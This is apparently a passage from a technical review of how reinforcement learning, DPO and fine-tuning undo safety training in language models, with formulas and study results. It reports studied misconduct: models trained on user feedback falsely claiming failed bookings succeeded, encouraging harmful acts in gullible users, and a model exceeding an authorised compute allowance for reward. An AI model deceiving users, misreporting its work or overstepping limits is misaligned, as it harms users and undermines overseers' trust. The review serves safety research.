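| Ministral 8B: unsafe answers | 21.5% | 43.8% | 56.5% |
| Ministral 8B: mathematics | 73.0% | 43.2% | 75.0% |

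On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that are more dangerous, reinforcement learning raised the share of unsafe answers from 6–20% to 73–84%. The models largely kept their general ability, and none lost more than about 2 percentage points across three tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

Gentler fine-tuning preserved more ability but usually had less effect. After the gentlest version, both Qwen models gave unsafe answers to about 23% of HarmBench requests. Ministral was a partial exception. The gentlest fine-tuning brought its rate of unsafe answers to 43% without hurting its mathematics score, although it lost about 4 points on general knowledge.

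Feng and colleagues also rewrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to give the asker an openly malicious purpose. The original models answered 15–16% correctly. After reinforcement learning they scored 50–65%, compared with 30–52% for the best fine-tuned versions. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low starting scores must largely reflect refusals. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the models answering with knowledge they already had, though the test cannot show whether training also taught them anything new.

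*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also rewarded harmful answers on a graded scale, reports a larger change. It tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of which had dedicated safety training. Before being rewarded for harmful answers, those four gave completely unsafe answers to 0% to 5.6% of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Afterward, they did so for 97% or more. On a second benchmark, the rate rose from 3–10% to 90–96%.

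The model that started at 0% had given no completely unsafe answers to the 520 requests. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, at which 12,800 rollouts would contain more than 70 such answers. The same model had also failed on 5% of the requests in the second benchmark, so it did not always refuse.

Liu, Li and colleagues found direct evidence that search matters. For Qwen3 8B, which had strong safety training, sampling more answers to each request raised the final share of unsafe answers from 84% to 94%. For Llama 3 8B, which was easier to make unsafe, the share was about 97% with or without the extra sampling. They adapted the algorithm to represent a worst case, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary training would produce.

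They also report that the same kind of training could make an unaligned model safer but could not restore a model they had made harmful. The exploration argument may explain this, since a model that complies with harmful requests almost every time gives safe answers too rarely for on-policy training to find and reward them.

Reinforcement learning probably preserves ability because it reinforces text that the model already writes, whereas fine-tuning makes it imitate text from elsewhere. Liu, Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests as 0.03 after reinforcement learning and 0.18 after fine-tuning. These must be averages per token, because such a large change in behaviour would require a far greater divergence over whole answers.

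In both studies the researchers chose the reward themselves, so the results show what a trainer with full control over the reward can do to a safety-trained model. They don't show how many bad labels an annotator would need to get the same effect.

### Entropy and the size of an update

Feng and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this kind of learning can go. It depends on the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers:

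$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same answer. Let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\bar H$ the average entropy over the training prompts. The bound is

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \;\leq\; L\,(R_{\max} + \beta\kappa)\,\sqrt{\bar H}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute value, that any answer can earn. The constant $\kappa$ limits how far the log-probability of any answer has moved from its value under the reference model, so this applies mainly to early training. $L$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

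The proof starts from the change that each sampled answer makes to the logits, which is proportional to the difference between that answer and the policy's average behaviour. The mean squared size of this difference is $1 - \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$, which is also the probability that two independently sampled answers differ. When they almost never differ, on-policy training has almost nothing to compare. This probability is at most $H$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the square root.

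The bound can be very loose. In the two-answer example, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the plan, a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty, the entropy is about 0.001, and the bound allows a gradient of up to 0.032 on the logits. The actual gradient is about 0.00014, more than 200 times smaller. High entropy doesn't guarantee learning, because a policy that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand wordings of the same refusal has an entropy of 6.9 but produces nothing harmful to reinforce. The bound also rises with $R_{\max}$, so if the trainer can set larger rewards, low entropy slows learning less than the square root alone suggests.

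Entropy can also rise as a model becomes harmful. Feng and colleagues saw it fall while reinforcement learning improved a model's mathematics, but Liu, Li and colleagues measured an increase on harmful requests, from 2.63 to 3.15. The increase seems natural if a model moves from a few stock refusals to long, varied answers. The bound still gives a condition that would stop the search, and Feng and colleagues based a defence on making a model's answers to harmful requests nearly deterministic before its release.

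### How much safety training limits the search

Safety training seems to give more protection when a model can also earn the reward safely. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train models on the approval of simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices or agreement with their politics. In a therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to encourage harmful behaviour much more in these users than in others. Chat models of the same size showed little or none of this. Chat models are also trained to follow instructions in general, so safety training may not explain the whole difference.

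Answers didn't have to be harmful to get high ratings from the simulated users. Asking the user a question, for example, tended to raise the score in the therapy setting, and larger chat models earned high rewards with much less harmful advice. Safe answers were common and could earn a good reward, so training could reinforce those instead. This probably explains why similar-sized models mostly stayed safe here but became harmful when Feng and colleagues and Liu, Li and colleagues rewarded harm itself.

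A model's behaviour before training was a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. Chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable tendency to treat the two groups of users differently in the therapy setting. Halfway through training, the 4-billion-parameter model changed sharply, and it ended up more exploitative than two smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model initially assigned to harmful and safe answers. More capable models in a family assigned lower probabilities to harmful answers relative to safe ones, but this did not predict which of them would become harmful in which setting. An initial tendency too small to measure may still affect the outcome, and so may features of a model that its first answers don't reveal.

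Eshuijs and colleagues argue that GRPO can reinforce only what a model produces consistently, whereas methods that select the highest-scoring answers from a large pool of prompts can train on a single rare harmful answer if it scores well. They did not compare the two experimentally. "Consistently" may also be too strong, since a lone harmful answer can receive the largest advantage in its group. But one update is small, and later updates on other prompts may cancel it, so a harmful answer generally has to recur before the model learns to produce it regularly.

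### Datasets that supply the harmful answer

Offline training doesn't depend on this search, because the dataset already contains the harmful answer. In the simplified two-answer policy, supervised fine-tuning on the plan raises the plan's log-odds with strength $1-p$, which is greatest when the plan is rare. The first DPO update on a pair that has the plan as the preferred answer and the refusal as the rejected one has strength $\beta/2$, no matter how unlikely the plan is.

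| | Plan has probability 1 in 10 | Plan has probability 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training, reward gap of 1 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| First DPO update | $0.5\beta$ | $0.5\beta$ |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the plan | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

An offline method can therefore train on answers that the model would hardly ever produce during on-policy training. A dataset supplier who writes both answers in each preference pair can include such answers without waiting for the model to generate them.

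A stronger initial push toward harmful answers doesn't necessarily produce a more harmful model, though. On Llama 3 8B, Liu, Li and colleagues obtained completely unsafe answers to 97% of requests with on-policy training, 84% with supervised fine-tuning and only 42% with DPO, even though the DPO data paired harmful answers with refusals and marked the harmful ones as better. The DPO model often repeated the request instead of answering it. The DPO loss falls when the harmful answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal, which can happen even as the model learns to write something else.

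### Pairs of refusals that teach compliance

The same weakness can make a model harmful even when every label is correct. Suppose a model gives one wording of a refusal 60% of the time, a second wording 35% of the time, and a harmful answer 5% of the time, and a preference pair labels the first refusal as better than the second. Training could change these probabilities to 30%, 5% and 65%. The DPO loss would fall because the first refusal would go from 1.7 times as likely as the second to 6 times as likely, even though the model would now give the harmful answer most of the time.

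In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers. To see where it goes, they trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the probability moved to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

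Their explanation is based on how a language model chooses its next word. The model represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers), and each word in its vocabulary has a vector too. A word scores highly if its vector points in a similar direction to the text's. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the winning word's vector minus the losing word's, so anything the two words have in common cancels out.

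In an invented example, the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$. The large first entry, which represents negation, is the same for "No" and "Never", so it cancels in their difference, $(0, 2)$. A small step in that direction teaches the model to prefer "No" to "Never" by raising the score of "No" by 2 units and lowering that of "Never" by 2, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 4.

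A safety-trained model asked for two answers to a harmful request usually produces two refusals, which tend to be very similar. Razin and colleagues built a dataset of such pairs for Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using the models' own answers to unsafe requests. They labelled any refusal as better than any harmful answer and used a separate reward model to choose between answers of the same kind. More than 70% of the pairs were two refusals. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but on the training requests Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests the models had not trained on.

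Refusal rates dropped in the same way when Razin and colleagues trained on the pairs of refusals alone, so the drop did not depend on the pairs of harmful answers that were also in the dataset. Picking the winner at random between two answers of the same kind gave similar results. Auditing the refusal pairs for harmful preferences would therefore reveal nothing wrong, and changing which refusal was marked as the winner would not help.

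On-policy training has a safeguard that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. If the policy starts to comply with harmful requests, its harmful answers appear among the rollouts, and a sound reward model scores them below the refusals. The next updates make them less likely. A fixed dataset may not include the harmful answers the policy has started to give, in which case no label marks them as worse than a refusal.

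To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed a score called centred hidden embedding similarity:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\; \sum_k h^{l}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^{w}_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{w}_k$ is the vector the model computes just before writing the $k$-th token of the winning answer, and $h^{l}_k$ is the same for the losing answer. The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly, and the second measures the winner's similarity to itself. On two general preference datasets, higher scores predicted larger falls in the winner's probability, but a count of differences in wording did not predict them. For the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length so that it would not select pairs mainly by how long the answers were.

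Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than keeping all the data and adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. A developer who doesn't want to discard at least 85% of a safety dataset could instead collect more varied answers. DPO didn't lower refusal rates when Razin and colleagues used answers from a wide range of models, with labels from human raters.

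## Why safety training does not stop the model from learning bad preferences

Safety training lowers the probability of harmful answers, but the usual objective allows the next round of training to raise it again. If a harmful answer receives a higher reward than a safe one, earlier safety training only increases the KL penalty for giving the harmful answer often.

### The policy that the objective favours

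For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty combine into one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by its total over all answers, $Z(x)$, gives one:

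$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. A starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a language model gives every token some probability, so no harmful answer starts at zero.

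For one unsafe answer $y_u$ and one safe answer $y_s$ with a reward gap of $\Delta$, the rescaling cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_u \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_s \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose that after safety training, the model gives the bank robbery plan 1 time in 10,000 and otherwise refuses. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the plan's reward is 1 higher than the refusal's, the best policy multiplies the odds of the plan by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 2.2 to 1, so the policy gives the plan 69% of the time. If a refusal gets a reward of 0, this policy has an average reward of 0.69 and a KL penalty of about 0.57. The reference model has no KL penalty but gets almost no reward, so the policy that usually helps with the robbery scores higher on the objective.

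The plan becomes more likely than the refusal once the gap exceeds

$$\beta \log \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the plan's starting probability. Here that tipping point is about 0.92. If safety training had made the plan another 10,000 times rarer, 1 in 100 million, the tipping point would only double, to 1.84.

If a reward model fits its labels exactly, a gap of 0.92 means about 72% of the labels favour the unsafe answer, and a gap of 1.84 means about 86% do. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on a hazardous topic favoured the unsafe answer, giving a gap of 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would raise the probability of an unsafe answer from 1 in 10,000 to about 99%, but from 1 in 100 million to only about 1%. The extra safety training helps, but only against a limited range of bad feedback.

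Additional safety training has a much larger effect on how long on-policy training takes to find the harmful answer. The formula leaves this out because it describes only the end point of perfect optimisation. If the model gives the harmful plan once in 100 million answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 12,800 rollouts falls from about 72% in the earlier example to about 1 in 7,800. The additional training therefore doubles the reward gap needed at the optimum, but multiplies the expected number of rollouts before the first harmful answer by 10,000. A model can appear resistant to a bad reward simply because training has not yet sampled a harmful answer.

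### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real prompts have many possible answers, and neither the safe nor the unsafe ones all earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for this case. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

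The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's answers, those with the behaviour tend to have high values of $e^{r/\beta}$. The result follows from averaging $g$ over $\pi^*$ using the formula above, then subtracting its average over the reference model. The model's safety training and the developer's intentions affect the result only through the starting probabilities and the reward.

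If the behaviour starts with probability $p$, the change can also be written as

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_u - m_s)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_u$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the unsafe answers and $m_s$ is its average over the safe ones. The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a behaviour can grow even when its average reward is lower. Suppose every safe answer earns 0.5, while 99% of unsafe answers earn 0 and the remaining 1% earn 1. Unsafe answers earn 0.49 less on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, $m_u$ is about 221 and $m_s$ about 148, so unsafe answers become more common. With $\beta = 1$, the figures are about 1.02 and 1.65, and unsafe answers become rarer. A developer who checks only the average reward gap could miss this reversal.

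When $\beta$ is large, the optimisation is weak and the average gap reliably predicts the change in how often the behaviour occurs, which is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the gap, divided by $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, averaged over a set of prompts, is positive, any sufficiently weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common on those prompts.

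A confident starting model resists weak optimisation because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer. With $\beta = 10$ and a gap of 1, the probability of an unsafe answer rises by 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 0.001 points if it starts at 1 in 10,000. Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only while $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is small compared with $1/p$. In the bank robbery example, $p(1-p)$ is also about 0.0001, but the other factor is about 6,900, so the plan's probability rises by 69 points.

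### Safety training against a reward for harm

The most direct recent test fits the view that safety training can delay a model from learning bad preferences but not prevent it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution. This written set of rules included avoiding serious harm and being honest. The training used documents about the rules, examples of the model applying them, and reinforcement learning with another model as the judge. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers, but only for requests in the style of a mathematics problem.

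Halfway through training, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, up from 8% at the start. The character-trained models did so for 60%, but by the end they had reached about the same rate as the original model. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, though they still reached 65%.

A control model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay. The character training may have made the model less likely to answer harmful requests in some more general way.

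Forgetting the rules does not fully explain the character-trained models' harmful answers. Before 92% of these answers, the models wrote in their reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, for example because a makeshift blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not bring their rate of harmful answers back near its earlier level.

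Some effects of the character training lasted outside the rewarded behaviour. On a test of honesty, lying increased in the original model but barely in the character-trained ones. Khursheed and colleagues studied only one model and trained it once on each constitution. Half the requests in the reinforcement learning were in the rewarded style, far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident.

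Other work has looked at values taught through midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what the model had learned, although its main experiments used one fairly simple setting. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from two versions of Qwen3 32B. In a single run, the version with midtraining lost much less of its trained behaviour during later training on harmless examples than the version without it.

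These results are compatible because the later training differed. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training lasted in some earlier studies because the later reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behaviour.

### Refusals that depend on a few tokens

The formulas above treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes it one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A robbery plan might have a probability of 1 in 10,000 only because the model almost never begins a helpful reply to a request for one. If the model is likely to write the rest of the plan once it has begun, later training needs to change only the opening to make the whole plan likely.

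In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that safety training mainly changes how a response begins, which they called shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model, began its responses to 96% of a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made the pretrained model begin with an apology and "but I cannot", it gave harmful answers to only 2%. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal, so it needed little from safety training beyond learning to start one.

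They then compared the models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between each safety-trained model and its pretrained version was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they made the safety-trained models continue from the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People rarely write examples that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse, so the model doesn't learn to do this from supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's answers open with a refusal, training rarely penalises what follows a harmful opening.

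The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama chat model on a small set of harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two updates and 88% after six, and the first few tokens changed most. These figures are a poor basis for estimating how quickly rewarding harmful answers would have the same effect, because in on-policy training the model would have to sample a helpful opening before it could be rewarded for one.

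*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why safety training changes the early tokens of a refusal most. After the first words of a refusal, the pretrained model already gives the rest a high probability, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the model gives the next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradient of its probabilities at that position is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

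The proof requires next-token probabilities close to 1. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama models and found that they rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, where the bound rules nothing out. The measurements support the general tendency, but the theorem doesn't establish how strong it is. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the same pattern to early tokens receiving gradients from more parts of the loss, because they affect every later prediction.

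Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem. They found that a model can produce harmful text even after refusing for many tokens, because it tends to continue the most recent text. Longer refusals would not prevent this, so they propose training models to go back to refusing if an answer turns harmful at any point.

The number of words that matter also appears small. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified 50 tokens, including "cannot" and "but", that a safety-trained Qwen model used with more confidence than its pretrained version. Raising the scores of these tokens in the pretrained model was enough to produce refusals and cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 safety tokens raised the rate to only 41.5%, so most answers were not harmful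 even without them.

Several newer methods try to make refusals depend less on their opening words. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training. This direction is a pattern in a model's internal activations that differs between harmful and harmless requests, and removing it can stop a model from refusing. The model therefore had to learn to refuse without relying on the pattern in any one place. This training cut the success of attacks that used prompts or changed the model's internals by about 95% in four model families. The researchers left fine-tuning attacks out of scope, so their results don't show how the models would respond to a reward for harm.

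*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request and commits to a decision before replying. Training changes the model's probabilities throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, rather than mainly at the start of the answer. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe. To make replies less safe, a bad reward might therefore only need to change the decision.

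### When refusals survive further training

A strong enough KL penalty can keep harmful answers rare, but it would also limit useful learning. In the bank robbery example, a $\beta$ of about 0.22 would hold the plan's probability to 1%. Suppose a better answer to a harmless question starts at 1% and has the same reward advantage of 1. Its probability would rise to 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to about 50% with $\beta = 0.22$.

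Wang, Shi and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. A weak penalty failed to preserve refusals, and a strong one prevented the model from learning its new task. A penalty that applied mainly to the safety tokens worked better.

Stopping training early can also help. Halfway through Khursheed and colleagues' training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers 22 percentage points less often than the original model, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end. Very low entropy on harmful requests helps only against on-policy training.

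Most reinforcement learning doesn't reward harmful answers. Developers often train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, examined whether such training weakens a model's refusals. They prove that it doesn't change the optimal policy's average safety if task success and safety are statistically independent under the starting model. This also follows from the covariance theorem, since independent quantities have zero covariance.

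The proof considers one prompt at a time. A model that trains only on mathematics problems earns no reward on harmful requests, so under the formula its answers to them would not change. But a real network uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so a habit it learns from mathematics can carry over to harmful requests, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Cho and colleagues compared eight trained models with the models they had started from, using five sets of harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it rose by 24.8 points. The average for reinforcement learning includes two models that started from a mathematics model with few refusals to lose, since it gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest set. The models that had started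 from general chat models did slightly worse on that set:

| Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on code, 7B | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, 7B | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, 32B | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 32B (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 32B (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

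The increase in the 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning is about four standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance, although the model's results on the four smaller sets barely changed. Reinforcement learning did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the two methods used different data, so the choice of method may not explain the whole difference.

The KL penalty can't explain why most refusals survived. Cho and colleagues set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.001 or less in their own training. At that weight, giving a harmful response a reward 1 higher than a refusal would multiply the odds of the harmful response over the refusal by at least $e^{1000}$.

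A better explanation is that on-policy training changes a model no more than the task requires. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the starting model in KL divergence, so it preserves more of the model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. The experiments measured general abilities, but refusals could survive for the same reason. When the task is to give harmful answers, even the closest policy that solves it must refuse less often than the starting model.

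*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found much greater damage from harmless training. It tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained on mathematics, code and similar material. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, they did so for 60–95%, including models trained only with reinforcement learning.

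Part of the disagreement with Cho and colleagues may come from how each team counted harm. Yong and Bach set the threshold at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, while the figures in the table come from a classifier that labeled responses as either harmful or not. The teams also used different requests and mostly different models. Still, the gap is too wide for scoring alone to explain, so training on a reward unrelated to harm doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests.

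The reasoning models could still identify 95–99% of the requests as unsafe when the researchers asked. Before complying, many made up an excuse for the user, such as that the request was part of a security test. Yong and Bach found that training one model on reasoning made its internal activations on harmful requests more like its activations when complying. If answering every question helps a model earn rewards on mathematics, it may learn to answer harmful questions too.

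*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tested a similar idea with supervised fine-tuning on harmless requests that a model initially refused. The model at first refused over 90% of the requests in each of two versions of the data. After learning to answer them, it complied with 69% of *harmful* requests when trained on the first version and 5% when trained on the second. The second version allowed the model to learn a narrow exception, while the first required it to become less inclined to refuse in general. Ordinary harmless data had a much smaller effect. The study did not test reinforcement learning, but a reward that penalises unnecessary refusals could create a similar pressure.

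How often a model refuses harmful requests can also change from one stage of a normal training pipeline to the next. The developer Reflection used safety tasks for 5% of one reinforcement learning mix, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during that stage and fell by 4.4% in the next.

A reward can accurately measure useful work and still favour breaking the rules. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks such as completing computing jobs within an authorised allowance. The instructions stated the limit, and the model could finish the basic task within it, but exceeding it allowed more work and earned more reward. When a quarter of the training tasks had this kind of conflict, the model learned to exceed the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of attempts on one task.

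Some violations appeared on tasks where Shen had seen none before training. For one group of nine cases, the earlier finding of no violations was based on 36 attempts, which could easily miss a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time. The reward may therefore have amplified a rare behaviour instead of creating a new one.

Shen also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. With this penalty, the best strategy that follows the rules scores higher than breaking them only if the penalty exceeds the extra reward from the violation. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed along the way, a model trained with the penalty completed 89% of attempts without a violation, versus 53% for one trained on the task reward alone. The environment recorded every action, so every violation could be penalized. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such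 record of which answers are harmful.

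## What models learn when users reward harmful answers

A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, not that the answer was good for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a safety-trained model learns from such feedback when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Some of the simulated users were gameable: a model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. These users wanted encouragement for a bad idea, or couldn't see what the model had done.

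### Repeated training on thumbs up and down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Before the experiment, it behaved well in almost all of their conversations, except for some about risky actions. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none had to be repeated. Llama 3 8B also played the users, except in one setting where it was not realistic enough, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead.

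The simulated users rated answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on this feedback with KTO, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped improving. A company that regularly retrains its chatbot on recent feedback would be following a similar process.

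Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Training on the extremes probably helped, because selecting the highest-rated answers lets even a rare harmful one affect training, as Eshuijs and colleagues argued. KTO was not essential, since Williams and colleagues got similar results, more slowly and less reliably, from a method that only imitated the best-rated conversations.

### Therapy, bookings, advice and politics

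In the therapy setting, simulated users each described one of twelve problems, such as gambling, theft or violence. They said they badly wanted to give in, and approved of answers that supported doing so. The model learned to encourage them and leave out the consequences. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing.

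In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the tool and tended to give negative feedback if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to avoid mentioning it, most often by saying that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked for more details as if it had not yet tried, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea, for example because of the weather. The assumption that every user is gameable is most plausible here, because even users who are not unusually gullible are likely to be pleased with a false booking until they try to use it.

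In the advice setting, undecided simulated users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. Whether they went ahead depended on how persuasive the conversation had been. Those who did had a good experience and rated the model's later answers more highly. The model learned to play down the risks, and a much larger share of users took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding users' harmful choices so reliably is unrealistic.

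The political questions came from users with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views. The model already tended to agree with users before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly even with the most extreme opinions.

Problematic behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues tuned the training less carefully for these models, so they expect the results to understate the possible effect. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, in case longer exchanges allowed more elaborate manipulation. Training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

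### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Many people in therapy would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement for a habit they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users and others. Each conversation began with notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

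Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. To see why training favours this, suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by $a$ points and lowers anyone else's by $b$. Let $s$ be the share of users who are gameable, and let $h_g$ and $h_o$ be how often the model gives harmful answers to gameable users and to others. Compared with a model that always answers safely, the average rating changes by

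$$s\,h_g\,a - (1-s)\,h_o\,b$$

This is highest when $h_g = 1$ and $h_o = 0$, however small $s$ is. If 2% of users are gameable and both $a$ and $b$ are 3 points, giving harmful answers to everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points, while giving them only to gameable users would raise it by 0.06. A developer watching the average would hardly notice such a small rise, but in a conversation with a gameable user, a harmful answer still earns 3 points more than a harmless one.

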